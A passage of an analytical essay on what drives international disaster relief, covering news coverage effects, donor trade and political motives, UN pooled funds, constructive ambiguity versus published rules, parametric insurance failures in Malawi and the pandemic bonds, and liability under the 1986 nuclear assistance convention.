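Disasters in the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than other disasters. But worse disasters attract both reporters and aid, and officials who already plan to help may alert the press. Adjusting for the numbers of people killed and affected reduced the gap to between 13 and 16 points. Eisensee and Strömberg used unrelated news as an instrumental variable to isolate the effect of coverage.

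Most network broadcasts lasted half an hour, so a big story pushed out coverage of foreign disasters. One measure of competing news was whether a disaster happened during any of 18 Olympic Games. The other was how long the networks spent on their top three news segments in the 40 days after the disaster. This time rises when a story such as the O.J. Simpson verdict dominates the broadcast.

| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief |
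|---|---|---|
| **Olympic Games under way** | −5 points | −6 points |
| **Top three segments run 2.4 minutes longer** | −4 points | −3 points |

In the second row, about four fewer of every 100 disasters make the news during a busy period and three fewer get relief, so most disasters that lose coverage apparently lose relief too. Using both measures together, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by about 70 points for these borderline disasters. The standard error is 25 points, so the true effect could be as low as 20. Using the Olympics alone, the estimate is 110 points, an impossible change in a probability, which shows how imprecise the method is.

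Across all disasters, television coverage probably raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, for example, would have brought American relief even without coverage, and many small disasters would have received none even if they had been televised.

Relief also depends on need in these data, but only weakly. A tenfold rise in the death toll raises the chance of relief by only about 10 percentage points. Because this effect is so weak, it takes many more deaths to offset even a small disadvantage. A disaster during the Olympics must kill about three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

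The Games probably affected relief by distracting reporters rather than officials. Leaving out the four most political Summer Games barely changed the estimate, and the Olympics are unlikely to keep many ambassadors too busy to declare a disaster.

A bigger limitation is that the study measured whether a disaster got any relief, not how much. For most of the period, an ambassador's declaration released at most $25,000, and officials decided separately whether to send more. News coverage might therefore have had little effect on where most of the money went.

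### Which disasters make the news

The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, but fewer than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that a food shortage would have to kill about 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as an eruption that killed one. The sample contains only 38 food shortages, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but food shortages clearly had to kill more people than eruptions to be covered. A disaster in Africa had to kill about 45 times as many people as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage.

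The disaster office responded to 30% of droughts but only 21% of earthquakes, which shows that officials often helped without television coverage. This doesn't rule out a bias toward televised disasters, because the droughts killed far more people on average.

News coverage of disasters is still uneven. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) counted how often foreign media mentioned a country before and after each of 3,769 disasters, using more than 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Mentions rose by 7.4% in the three days after an earthquake, by 2.1% after wildfires and by 1.3% after storms, but Fetzer and Garg found no reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

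A drought has no obvious first day, so a short window detects coverage of it poorly. Counting every article about a country also makes coverage of a local flood hard to notice if the country is always in the news. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap between floods and earthquakes, though, and a longer window gave much the same pattern.

Coverage also depends on where people died. Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that a storm killing 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much extra attention in the German media as one killing 43 in Italy. In the Indian media, it predicts that a storm killing 45 people in Bangladesh gets as much as one killing 100 in Italy. Deaths drew more coverage when the countries had stronger social ties, while trade and colonial history had much weaker effects. The model explains only about 19% of the variation in coverage.

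For *The influence of news coverage on humanitarian aid*, Scott, Bunce and Wright asked aid officials how coverage affects their budgets. The officials said it leads the public, charities and politicians to press for extra emergency money. They also said it has no effect on their annual humanitarian allocations, which are much larger, and many reported giving more of that money to "forgotten crises". Officials would prefer to describe their main budget as free from media pressure, so these answers need checking against the funding figures.

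### Allies, opponents and former colonies

In *Determinants of International Emergency Aid*, Fink and Redaelli (2011) found that need was a major influence on emergency aid after 270 disasters, but that donors also favoured small countries, nearby countries, oil exporters and their own former colonies. They found the same preferences in an earlier version of the paper, which covered more than 400 disasters.

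Donors may have practical reasons for some of these preferences. A neighbour can get rescue teams to the disaster sooner, and a former colonial power often shares a language with the affected country and knows its ministries. The preference for oil exporters is harder to excuse, because they can usually pay for more of their own relief.

Fink and Redaelli also found that donors favoured countries that were politically less aligned with them, the opposite of what we would expect if they were rewarding allies. Other studies don't find a clear preference for allies either. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, formal allies of the United States were no more likely to get relief, but this was a weak test because it relied on the few countries whose alliances had changed, such as Iran after 1979. Raschky and Schwindt's *On the Channel and Type of International Disaster Aid* (2009) found that voting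 with a donor at the UN did not raise a country's chance of receiving disaster aid.

In *The Speed of Aid*, Fuchs and Siewers (2025) found that donors were quickest to help countries whose UN votes were most or least like their own. The pattern was not statistically significant once they adjusted for other factors, but they offer a reasonable explanation for it. Development aid requires years of cooperation, which is hard to arrange with an unfriendly government. Emergency aid requires very little negotiation, so a donor can use it to improve relations with a government it otherwise avoids.

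At the time of the January 2010 earthquake, Haiti recognised Taiwan and therefore had no diplomatic relations with China. Taiwan sent rescue and medical teams, but China's first rescue team arrived two days before Taiwan's.

Aid meant to win over an opponent is still political steering. If donors court opponents as well as reward allies, the countries that lose out are those with no strong relationship, good or bad, with any donor.

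### Trade partners and trade rivals

The evidence for commercial motives is stronger. Fuchs and Siewers measured how long 43 donors took to commit aid in 516 emergencies between 2000 and 2022, leaving out slow disasters such as droughts. After they adjusted for the death toll, the recipient's income and other factors, the quarter of donor-recipient pairs that traded most had aid committed nine days sooner than the quarter that traded least.

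A big trading partner may also have a larger embassy and better contacts, so it could respond faster for reasons unrelated to commercial interest. Fuchs and Siewers therefore ran a more demanding test of whether donors hurry when a commercial rival has just committed aid.

Two donors counted as rivals if they sold similar goods to the stricken country. The overlap score adds up the smaller of their two export shares for each type of goods. If one donor's exports there are 60% machinery and 40% food, and the other's are 30% machinery and 70% food, the score is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Identical shares would score 1.

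Fuchs and Siewers then followed each donor day by day for up to 180 days. On an average day, a donor that hadn't yet given had about a 0.1% chance of committing aid. Each other donor that had committed in the previous three days raised this chance by 0.3 percentage points. But this general tendency to follow disappeared once Fuchs and Siewers accounted for trade rivalry. A commitment by a donor with identical exports raised the chance by 1.2 percentage points. About a third of that effect was on when a donor gave, and the rest on whether it gave at all.

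After an earthquake in eastern Turkey in October 2011, France, Russia, Japan and Austria committed aid within three days, and Spain followed on the fourth day. Spain's export overlaps with those four countries add up to about 2.0, so by the researchers' estimate, the four commitments raised Spain's chance of committing aid that day by about 2.4 percentage points.

Because Fuchs and Siewers compared donors on the same day of the same emergency, an aftershock or a news report that reached all of them can't explain the result. They also pretended that a country's main long-term donor had committed aid a few days before it did, and other donors showed no reaction to these false dates. These checks make it fairly convincing that donors respond to their rivals, though export rivals may still resemble each other in ways the study didn't measure.

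The effect was clear only for disasters that killed between 18 and 275 people. Fuchs and Siewers think donors have to act fast after the worst disasters whatever their rivals do, and gain little goodwill from helping after minor ones. This pattern would resemble the bias in US disaster declarations, which is also strongest after disasters of medium severity. But their estimate for the deadliest fifth of disasters was as large as any other, though less precise, so rivalry may matter after those disasters too.

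Rivalry can benefit a stricken country if it brings help sooner. Countries with small markets are at a disadvantage because donors have few exports to protect there. It is unclear how much sooner the help arrives, because the study used commitment dates. Delivery dates were available for only 7% of the sample.

### How donors choose between cash and goods

Fuchs and Siewers found that trade rivalry had a clear effect on aid that one government gave directly to another, but not on aid that donors sent through international organisations, charities or the Red Cross.

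Raschky and Schwindt's model helps to explain this difference. A donor may want the stricken country to become stable again, and it may also want the goodwill of that country's government. Let *S* be the value to the donor of the stability its aid produces, and *I* the value of the goodwill. The donor can give directly (*D*) or through a multilateral agency (*M*), such as a UN body. If both options cost the same, the donor gives directly when

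*I*<sub>D</sub> − *I*<sub>M</sub> > *S*<sub>M</sub> − *S*<sub>D</sub>.

A donor choosing between direct aid and an agency weighs the extra goodwill from direct aid, which is more visible to the recipient government, against the extra stability from using an agency, which has more experience of preventing misuse. The agency's advantage is largest in badly governed countries. Donors face a similar choice between cash and goods, because a government can spend cash as it likes, while goods are usually harder to misuse.

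Raschky and Schwindt tested the model on 228 disasters between 2000 and 2007. Countries that relied more on fuel exports were more likely to get direct aid, and a donor's bigger trading partners were more likely to get cash. Badly governed countries were more likely to get help through an agency. Cash was also more likely for richer countries and for disasters with fewer deaths, which is hard to justify by need. These patterns came mainly from donors in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

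Commercial interests may therefore affect the quality of aid as well as the amount. A government that donors want to please is more likely to receive help in the form easiest to divert. Raschky and Schwindt also conclude that donors worry less about bad governance where they have interests at stake. Their oil results give some support to this, but in their trade results, good governance mattered more among close trading partners.

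### Whether the poorest and worst-hit countries get more

Arezki, Camara and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Disasters and Foreign Aid Allocation*, estimate that a disaster raises individual governments' aid commitments to a country by about 69%. Commitments rose by around 150% for countries in the second-richest quarter of recipients, but only about 65% for the poorest. They rose by about 180% for countries with fairly modest damage relative to the size of their economies, compared with about 80% for the worst hit. Arezki and colleagues conclude that donors respond selectively and leave the poorest countries at a disadvantage.

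However, percentages are a poor guide here. Suppose a very poor country normally receives $200 million a year and a middle-income country receives $40 million. A 65% increase gives the poor country another $130 million, while a 150% increase gives the middle-income country only another $60 million.

The researchers also replaced every zero in the aid data with one dollar so that they could take logarithms. This turns a donor's first small gift into an enormous percentage increase, which may help explain why their 69% is so much higher than the 18% an earlier study found after large disasters. Commitments were higher in the years before a disaster too, which suggests that something besides the disaster accounts for part of the rise. The study gives some reason to suspect, but does not establish, that donors neglect the poorest countries.

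### Aid from the UN

UN aid seems to follow need more closely. *Humanitarian need drives multilateral disaster aid* (2021), by Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues, examined UN aid after nearly 2,000 floods, storms, droughts and other climate-related disasters. The UN gave more where the hazard was more severe and the need more pressing, and seemed able to resist donors' strategic interests. ENN's *Humanitarian needs crucial for UN disaster relief after climate disasters* acknowledges that powerful donors may still have had some influence that the study missed.

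Giving through an international body doesn't by itself keep politics out, since powerful IMF members seem to win easier treatment for countries they favour. One likely reason the UN differs from the IMF is that donors have less control over UN money once they have paid it in, while IMF members vote on each loan.

However, the UN can allocate according to need only the money it controls, and donors fund its appeals very unevenly. *How news coverage influences countries' emergency aid budgets* (City St George's, 2021) reports that donors gave 92% of the UN's target for Iraq and 84% for Lebanon, but only 24% for Venezuela and 10% for South Sudan. In 2025, the appeal for Ukraine was six times better funded than the one for Honduras, according to *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid* (Dellmuth and Rost, 2026). ALNAP's *The funding story of 2025* reports that the United States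 sent 78% of its country-specific humanitarian funding that year to five countries.

These figures don't prove bias, because need is also concentrated in a few countries. When an appeal receives only a small share of the money it requested, planners may have inflated the request.

Rost and Clarke (2025), in *Why do governments fund some humanitarian appeals but not others?*, found that need, donors' interests and media coverage all affected the share of an appeal that was funded, with media coverage the most consistent factor. Appeals were better funded in countries that hosted many refugees, but the number of people displaced within the country made little difference. Donors may care more about refugees because people who have crossed one border might cross another.

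Dellmuth and Rost describe what seems to be the same research, covering appeals from 2000 to 2021. Crises with about 100,000 news articles a year were 24 percentage points better funded than those with 100. This fits poorly with the officials' claim that news doesn't affect their annual budgets. But this research has no equivalent of the Olympics test. Reporters often go where their own governments are already involved, and that involvement could raise funding without any coverage. The 24-point figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of the effect of coverage itself.

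### How much need explains, and what pooling can fix

None of this research gives a single figure for how much of the allocation is explained by need. Need probably explains most of the response to the worst disasters. In Fuchs and Siewers' data, donors had made about 95% of their commitments by day 50 after the deadliest quarter of disasters, compared with 81% or less after the others. Need explains much less of the response to moderately severe disasters. To have the same chance of American relief, a disaster in the busiest period for news had to kill six times as many people as one in the quietest.

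Pooling donations might reduce this bias, because the fund's managers, rather than individual donors, decide where the money goes. Dellmuth and Rost report that the UN's pooled funds largely follow need, though Rost helps run one of them, the Central Emergency Response Fund.

Whether a pool can correct the bias depends on its size. Suppose two countries have equal needs and donors have 100 to give. They give 80 directly, three-quarters of it to country A, and put 20 into a pool:

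| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct aid only** | 60 | 20 |
| **With the pool shared equally** | 70 | 30 |
| **With the whole pool given to B** | 60 | 40 |

The Central Emergency Response Fund is far too small to close the gap, even if it gave all its money to the neglected country. With direct aid this uneven, a pooled fund would need to hold at least a third of all the money to make the totals equal.

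Dellmuth and Rost find that donors tend to give more to countries the pooled fund has helped, instead of offsetting its effect by giving less. When Sweden announced aid for the famine in Somalia in 2017, for instance, it mentioned the fund's contribution. The fund is meant to pay out early, so its money would often come first even if it didn't influence donors. But the pattern remains after adjusting for need, conflict and trade, which makes some influence plausible.

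A pooled fund for a single country limits donors' influence less, because they still choose which country to help. The managers of the Venezuela fund that received $100 million from the United States could send it to the neediest towns there, but not to South Sudan. To take that choice away from donors, a fund has to collect their money before anyone knows which country will need it.

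## Should rescue be promised by rule or left uncertain?

A fund that collects its money in advance still has to decide whom to pay. Its members can publish the terms before any disaster or judge each request when it arrives. Central banks have often kept their terms vague so that no bank can be sure of a rescue.

### Why threats to refuse help fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains time inconsistency with the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but would find it worthwhile to build levees if the houses already existed. If people were sure that it would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know that it will protect the houses once they are there, so they build them, and the government then builds the levees.

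By the time the government in this example decides about the levees, refusing can no longer affect where people have built, so agreeing to them isn't careless or short-sighted.

A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem if the government kept to it, but rules can also be more flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action every time, such as never giving flood relief, from rules that vary the response with the circumstances. The second kind is easier to keep because it doesn't require anyone to abandon flood victims.

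### The case for constructive ambiguity

Constructive ambiguity means deliberately leaving it unclear whether a rescue will come and on what terms. Eddie George, the governor of the Bank of England, defended a version of it in a lecture, *The pursuit of financial stability* (1993). He argued that banks must be able to fail, because depositors with nothing to lose would choose whichever bank paid the most interest, however risky. He also said the Bank often had to conduct rescues in secret.

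*Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity* (Freixas 1999) works out when a central bank should behave this way. In the model, a central bank that can't commit in advance rescues any bank whose failure would cost more than the rescue. Banks anticipate this and arrange their borrowing to get the most out of a rescue.

A central bank that can commit to a policy does better if that policy varies by bank. It should always rescue a bank whose failure would do enormous damage. For other banks, it should set a condition based on how much uninsured debt they have, then rescue only some of those that meet it, chosen at random. Normally the condition is that uninsured debt is low. But if uninsured lenders help discipline a bank by watching it closely, the central bank may instead require that the debt be high. Refusing every rescue is almost never the best policy.

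A helper might randomise relief so that the state still has a reason to pay for prevention. In the running example, the state can spend 6 to halve a 20% risk of losing 100. If relief would cover half the loss and the state thinks it will come with probability *p*, prevention saves the state 10 − 5*p* on average. This is more than the cost of 6 only if *p* is below 80%.

| Chance of rescue | Does the state invest? | Requesting state's expected cost | Assisting state's expected cost | Total |
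|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | No | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Just under 80%** | Yes | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| **0%** | Yes | 16 | 0 | 16 |

If relief would cover half the loss and prevention costs 6, an assisting state can therefore help almost four times in five without removing the incentive to pay for prevention. The chance of rescue would have to be below 40% if relief covered the whole loss, and below 20% if relief covered half but prevention cost 9. Because the limit depends on both the relief and the cost of prevention, no single level of uncertainty preserves the incentive for every worthwhile measure.

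However, a smaller certain payment would work just as well in this example. An 80% chance of getting back half the loss is worth 40% of the loss on average. A firm promise of slightly less than 40% would give the state the same reason to invest, and nobody would be denied help by chance. This alternative is more useful for disaster relief, which can be given in any amount, than for central banks, since half a rescue may not stop a bank from failing.

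### Why ambiguity is hard to maintain

A helper that decides at random whether to rescue must sometimes refuse a state it would rather help, which takes as much commitment as keeping to a rule. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* rejects a policy of never rescuing banks as too costly to be credible, but its solution assumes that the lender can commit to rescuing them only some of the time.

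States can also estimate their chance of rescue from the helper's record. Freixas cites a 1995 study by the economists Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker, in which authorities rescued 73 of 104 failing banks. In the example, a state that expected relief at that rate, about 70%, would still invest if relief covered half the loss, but would stop if it covered more than 57%.

A short run of rescues can have the same effect. Suppose a government initially treats every probability of rescue from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After four rescues in a row, it should put the chance of the next one at 83%, which is too high to preserve prevention in the example. If the helper then refused once, the estimate would fall to 71%. But few donors would send nothing after an earthquake just to keep other governments uncertain, so the main uncertainty in disaster relief is how much aid will come.

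Uncertainty about rescue can delay help, because a government can't sign contracts for grain with money that may never arrive. Malawi declared an emergency over a drought in April 2016. In July the government put the cost of the response at $395 million and was still $304 million short, although the World Food Programme had warned that food had to be in place before the November rains made many roads impassable.

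American presidents have shown favouritism in granting aid after medium-sized disasters. Leaving rescue uncertain also makes such favouritism harder to detect, because a random refusal looks the same as a refusal to help a political opponent. A public lottery would prevent this, but it would be very hard to defend to the families who lost the draw.

### Bagehot's alternative

The journalist Walter Bagehot argued for a published rule after a banking crisis in London in 1866. According to Tucker (2024), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, Bagehot thought central banks should make clear that they would lend early and without limit, but only to sound firms, against good collateral, and at higher interest rates than in normal times. If depositors know that a sound bank can always borrow, they have less reason to rush to withdraw their money.

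Thomson Hankey, a former director of the Bank of England, objected that this would encourage recklessness. *Bagehot for Central Bankers* quotes Hankey calling it "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached" in Britain. But Bagehot's conditions partly answer the objection. A bank that has gambled away its capital isn't sound, so it gets nothing, and a sound bank has to pay for the help.

A government that has prepared for emergencies is the nearest equivalent to a sound bank. But when a bad bank closes, its customers can move to another, while the people of a badly prepared country usually have to stay, so a threat to refuse them all aid would be hard to believe.

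A much smaller penalty may be enough. Suppose the assisting state covers 50% of the loss if the requesting state has invested in prevention and 40% if it hasn't. A state that invests pays 6 for prevention and expects to bear losses of 5, for a total of 11. A state that doesn't invest expects to bear 12. The break-even rate for states that don't invest is 45%, so any rate below that restores the incentive. A threat to withhold a fifth of relief is also more credible than a threat to withhold all of it. But donors would need to check in advance which states had prepared, and resist making up the difference after the disaster.

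### Qualifying before the crisis

The IMF has used a similar approach since March 2009. Its Flexible Credit Line lets a government with very strong policies arrange a loan before it needs one. According to the IMF's *Flexible Credit Line and Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2025), the country can then draw the full amount at any time, with no policy conditions. If the arrangement lasts two years, the country must pass a review to keep its access in the second year.

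The IMF's *Flexible credit line (FCL)* (2023) lists sustainable public debt, low inflation and sound banks among the criteria for the credit line. Countries pay a yearly fee of 0.15% on the amount available up to twice their quota, and 0.30% on the part between two and six times their quota. In June 2025 Costa Rica obtained a $1.5 billion credit line, three times its quota, according to The Tico Times' *IMF Approves $1.5 Billion Flexible Credit Line for Costa Rica* (2025). At those rates it would pay about $3 million a year if it never borrowed.

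Colombia's case shows that the IMF will enforce these criteria. In April 2024, the IMF approved a two-year credit line for Colombia worth about $8.1 billion. The central government's deficit then rose to 6.7% of national output, above official targets (Aranguren Hernández 2025, *IMF suspends Colombia's flexible credit line amid fiscal concerns*). The IMF suspended access on 26 April 2025, and Colombia cancelled the line that October. Colombia had held such lines since 2009, so having one doesn't explain why its deficit grew in 2024.

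The IMF could be strict with Colombia because the country wasn't in crisis. It held $65.5 billion in reserves, according to Banco de la República's *Cancellation of the Flexible Credit Line with the International Monetary Fund* (2025). By contrast, the IMF had weakened its debt test for Greece in 2010, during a crisis. Colombia could still ask for an ordinary IMF loan with conditions, so the suspension removed its access to easier terms without ruling out a rescue.

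However, only Mexico, Colombia and Poland had signed up for the credit line by 2019, according to Essers and Ide's *The IMF and precautionary lending* (2019). The countries most likely to need rescuing can't qualify. The IMF can also accept a country that falls short on some of the criteria, so it doesn't apply them mechanically.

The World Bank offers a comparable credit line for natural disasters. A government must have a programme for managing disaster risk that satisfies the Bank, and it can then draw the money soon after declaring an emergency. Costa Rica took out the first of these loans, for $65 million, in 2008 and used it after an earthquake the following January. Governments declare their own emergencies, but they have less reason to exaggerate because they must repay what they draw. The risk-management requirement is a greater weakness, because the Bank can check laws and plans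 much more easily than it can check whether builders follow them.

### Paying by measurement

Parametric insurance pays according to a measured quantity such as wind speed or rainfall, regardless of the actual damage. So a government can't raise its payout by exaggerating losses, and preventing losses doesn't lower it.

Suppose the 20% risk in the running example comes from a storm. Without a flood wall the storm always causes a loss of 100, and with a wall it does so only half the time. The wall costs 6. The table compares the requesting state's expected cost under ordinary relief and under a parametric policy that donors pay for:

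| | No flood wall | Flood wall |
|---|---|---|
| **Relief covers half the damage** | 10 | 11 |
| **Policy pays 50 after every storm** | 10 | 6 |

With the parametric policy, the state keeps everything the wall saves, so it builds the wall. The donors' expected cost is 10 even with a wall, compared with 5 under ordinary relief, because the policy also pays out when the wall holds.

Caribbean governments set up a regional fund of this kind in 2007. It paid Haiti about $7.75 million within two weeks of the January 2010 earthquake, roughly a thousandth of the estimated $7.8 billion in damage and losses. Such a payment can keep a government working in the first weeks, but it is too small to pay for reconstruction.

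### Malawi's missing payout

The main weakness of parametric insurance is that the measurement that triggers payment may not match what happened. *The wrong model for resilience* (Jonathan Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes a costly example. In 2015 Malawi paid $4.7 million for a drought policy from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency with its own insurance company. The policy would pay up to $30 million if a computer model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people.

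In May 2016 the government, UN agencies and charities assessed that 6.5 million Malawians needed food aid. The insurance model's estimate was 20,594, so the policy paid nothing. The model also placed those people in the centre of the country, while the field assessments found the worst hunger in the south.

African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the rainfall data were accurate, but the model relied on an outdated assumption that farmers grew maize that took 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to a 90-day variety, which had less time to recover from a dry spell. Correcting this raised the estimate to about 2 million people. The insurer issued an amended policy and announced a payout of $8.1 million in November 2016.

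The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after Malawi declared an emergency, and covered 2% of the planned response. Malawi had expected any payout in May, in time to start distributing food by August. Reeves argues that the model also left out other factors, such as the rise in food prices and the damage from the previous year's floods and drought.

The policy had no procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. A Malawian official told Reeves that the insurer's staff had refused to reconsider and that the government had to appeal to the board. In September the finance minister told a newspaper that Malawi would get $4 million, about half of the final sum, which suggests bargaining. African Risk Capacity denied that it had negotiated and said it had only corrected the policy's assumption about the crop. Either way, it changed the policy after the drought. Keeping the original terms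 would have been absurd, but changing them gave other governments a reason to contest their own results.

Later payouts have also been slow. Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, examined 16 drought payouts made since 2020. The median payment came 116 days after the end of the growing season, or 68 days when they left out cases in which the model had missed the real losses. Another major cause of delay was approval of the government's plan for spending the money. Abolishing that safeguard would increase the risk of the money being diverted.

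Ward and colleagues found some improvement in how member countries plan for disasters, though other agencies were also working on this. Malawi eventually bought drought insurance again and received $11.2 million in August 2024, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank created its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after governments were slow to fund the response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014. Part of the facility insured the world's poorest countries. Investors bought bonds and would lose some of their money if an outbreak met set criteria. Donors paid premiums of $107.2 million for cover of up to $425 million.

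The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the criteria for a coronavirus payment, including at least 250 deaths, with 20 or more in each of at least two countries, and exponential growth in cases. At least 12 weeks also had to pass from the start of the outbreak. Counted from 31 December 2019, this waiting period ruled out any payment before 24 March 2020, however fast Covid-19 spread.

The growth criterion was first met on 31 March, but the firm that checked it needed data up to 13 April and confirmed the result only on 17 April. Ten days later the facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. It finished transferring the money in September.

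The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the criteria were met. The money was therefore less late for them than the global timeline suggests. But a grant for medical equipment is most useful before an epidemic takes hold, and the rules barred spending on preparedness. Donors got back more than they paid in premiums, so the main fault was the timing.

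Officials using their own judgement acted sooner. The World Bank announced its first general Covid-19 package on 3 March and approved the first operations on 2 April, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020). An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,200 people without triggering the insurance, since it barely crossed a border, but the facility's cash reserve, which a committee controlled, provided $50 million for that outbreak in 2019. The World Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

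### Flood insurance as a promise to stop paying relief

The United States has made the longest attempt to replace relief with a rule. Federal aid covered 6.2% of the damage from Hurricane Diane in 1955 but 48.3% of the damage from Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972, according to a history of flood policy by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress set up the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 to slow the growth in federal aid. Owners of new buildings would pay premiums that reflected their risk, and only communities that restricted building on flood plains could join.

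Congress allowed flood insurance discounts for older buildings and expected the discounts to disappear within about 25 years, as floods destroyed the buildings or owners rebuilt them. The discounts lasted much longer, but the share of policies with one fell from 75% in 1978 to 13% in 2018.

Congress tried to speed this up in 2012 with a law that phased out many discounts. Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey a few months later, and thousands of homeowners then faced large premium increases under new flood maps. In 2014 Congress reversed much of the law. In 2017, after more hurricanes, it also cancelled $16 billion that the programme owed the Treasury, so taxpayers covered losses that premiums were supposed to pay for.

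Enforcement was weak as well. A newspaper investigation found 112,480 insured buildings with ground floors below the required height and premiums that didn't reflect the danger. The programme also never replaced relief, since uninsured households can still get federal grants. It has made many owners pay for part of their own risk, which is an improvement over free relief. But one Congress couldn't bind the next, and lawmakers backed down when many voters faced higher bills at once.

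### Which decisions to fix in advance

Eligibility is the best thing to set by rule, because donors can decide it when there is no emergency. The IMF suspended Colombia without endangering anyone. A relief fund could inspect building codes and emergency reserves every two years and publish the results. States that failed would still get help after a disaster, but less of it or on harder terms. A fund that threatened to give them nothing would probably face the same pressure the IMF faced over Greece.

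Donors can also publish cost shares in advance. Governments could then work out what prevention is worth to them, and observers could easily spot an ally that received more than its share. Donors may still add money after a terrible disaster, as Congress did, so they should publish a share they would be willing to stick to. That is a reason to base it on what the population will urgently need, and to use a moderate penalty for poor preparation.

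The first payment should be automatic and fairly small. A small payment wastes little if it is triggered by mistake, so the fund can set the trigger low enough to pay early. The pandemic bonds, by contrast, released no money until there was strong proof. Governments can set similar standing terms for rescue teams by agreeing in advance on customs clearance and who pays for transport.

Judgement is necessary when the trigger misses a real emergency, as it did in Malawi. Reeves recommends a reserve for such cases, with a set procedure for reviewing a refusal to pay, and notes that this has proved essential in insurance schemes for individual farmers. A deadline of a few weeks would limit the delay, and reviewers who don't answer to the largest donors would have less reason to favour those donors' allies. People also have to decide how much long-term aid to send and whether to send it through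 the government, because no measurement taken before a disaster can show how badly a country will be hurt or whether its army will steal the food.

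## Who pays and who is liable under the 1986 nuclear assistance convention?

In the 1986 nuclear assistance convention, governments agreed in advance who would be liable if a foreign team caused damage while helping in an emergency. Each government still decides case by case whether to help and what to charge.

Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) negotiated the convention after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across much of Europe. They adopted it on 26 September, together with a companion treaty on reporting accidents. The convention needed the consent of only three states to come into force. Norway consented on the first day, and the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Belarus had followed by January 1987, so it took effect that February.

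### Asking for help

Article 2 of the United Nations' *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987) lets a state ask any other party, the IAEA or both for help with a nuclear accident, even one that began elsewhere. If a reactor accident contaminates a neighbouring country that has no reactors, for example, both countries can ask. The requesting state must specify what help it needs, or work this out with the helper if it can't.

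A state that receives a request must promptly answer whether it can help, how much and on what terms. It has no duty to help, and the summary in the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* likewise leaves the decision to each state. The IAEA must pass the request on to states that may have the right resources, and coordinate the help if the requesting state wants it to.

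Under Article 3, the requesting state directs all the work on its territory unless the two sides agree otherwise. The assisting party normally appoints someone to run its own team from day to day, in cooperation with the local authorities. The requesting state must also protect the team and make sure its equipment is returned.

### Paying for the help

Under Article 7, the assisting state can offer its help for free or charge for some or all of it. If it charges, the requesting state must promptly repay the costs of that help, although the assisting state can later postpone or cancel the debt.

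A state deciding whether to help for free must consider the nature of the accident, where it began, the needs of developing countries, the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities, and any other relevant factors. The treaty doesn't assign weights to these factors or require free help for anyone. Egypt declared that it reads the article as giving special consideration to developing countries. The United States declared that it may charge for its help unless it explicitly says otherwise.

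The article doesn't explain why the place of origin matters. Presumably a country that suffers from its neighbour's accident has a better claim to free help than the country that ran the reactor. Favouring the neighbour would also make sense for preventing moral hazard, because it could not have prevented the accident. The list doesn't mention whether the requesting state had taken proper care, so a helper would have to consider this under "any other relevant factors".

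### Paying when something goes wrong

Suppose a foreign team damages property or injures someone while it is helping. Article 10 puts most of the cost on the requesting state. For damage within its territory, that state:

- may not sue the assisting state or its team
- must deal with claims that other people bring against them, and cover the cost
- must compensate the assisting state for dead or injured staff and for lost or damaged equipment, apart from consumables.

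The only general exception is wilful misconduct by the person who caused the harm. Carelessness doesn't remove the protection, even when it is extreme enough to count as gross negligence.

This makes some sense because the state that directs the work also bears most of the risk. Without protection from liability, a government might hesitate to send engineers into a damaged reactor, where any mistake could be very expensive.

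The protection seems to stop at the border, however. Article 10 covers only damage caused within the requesting state's territory or another area it controls. By inference, if a team released contaminated water that flowed into a third country, the article would not clearly oblige the requesting state to cover claims from there.

### Who has opted out

A state can declare that it won't be bound by these liability terms, either entirely or only in cases of gross negligence. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists every party's declarations under *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*. Twenty-four states have rejected the terms entirely, including Canada, France, India, Peru, South Korea and Spain. Another eight, including China, Italy and Pakistan, have rejected them only in cases of gross negligence. Together these 32 states make up a quarter of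 those that have joined.

Of the 31 parties that run nuclear power plants, seven (23%) opted out completely, compared with 18% of the parties without plants. The states that opted out completely aren't mainly poor ones worried about large bills.

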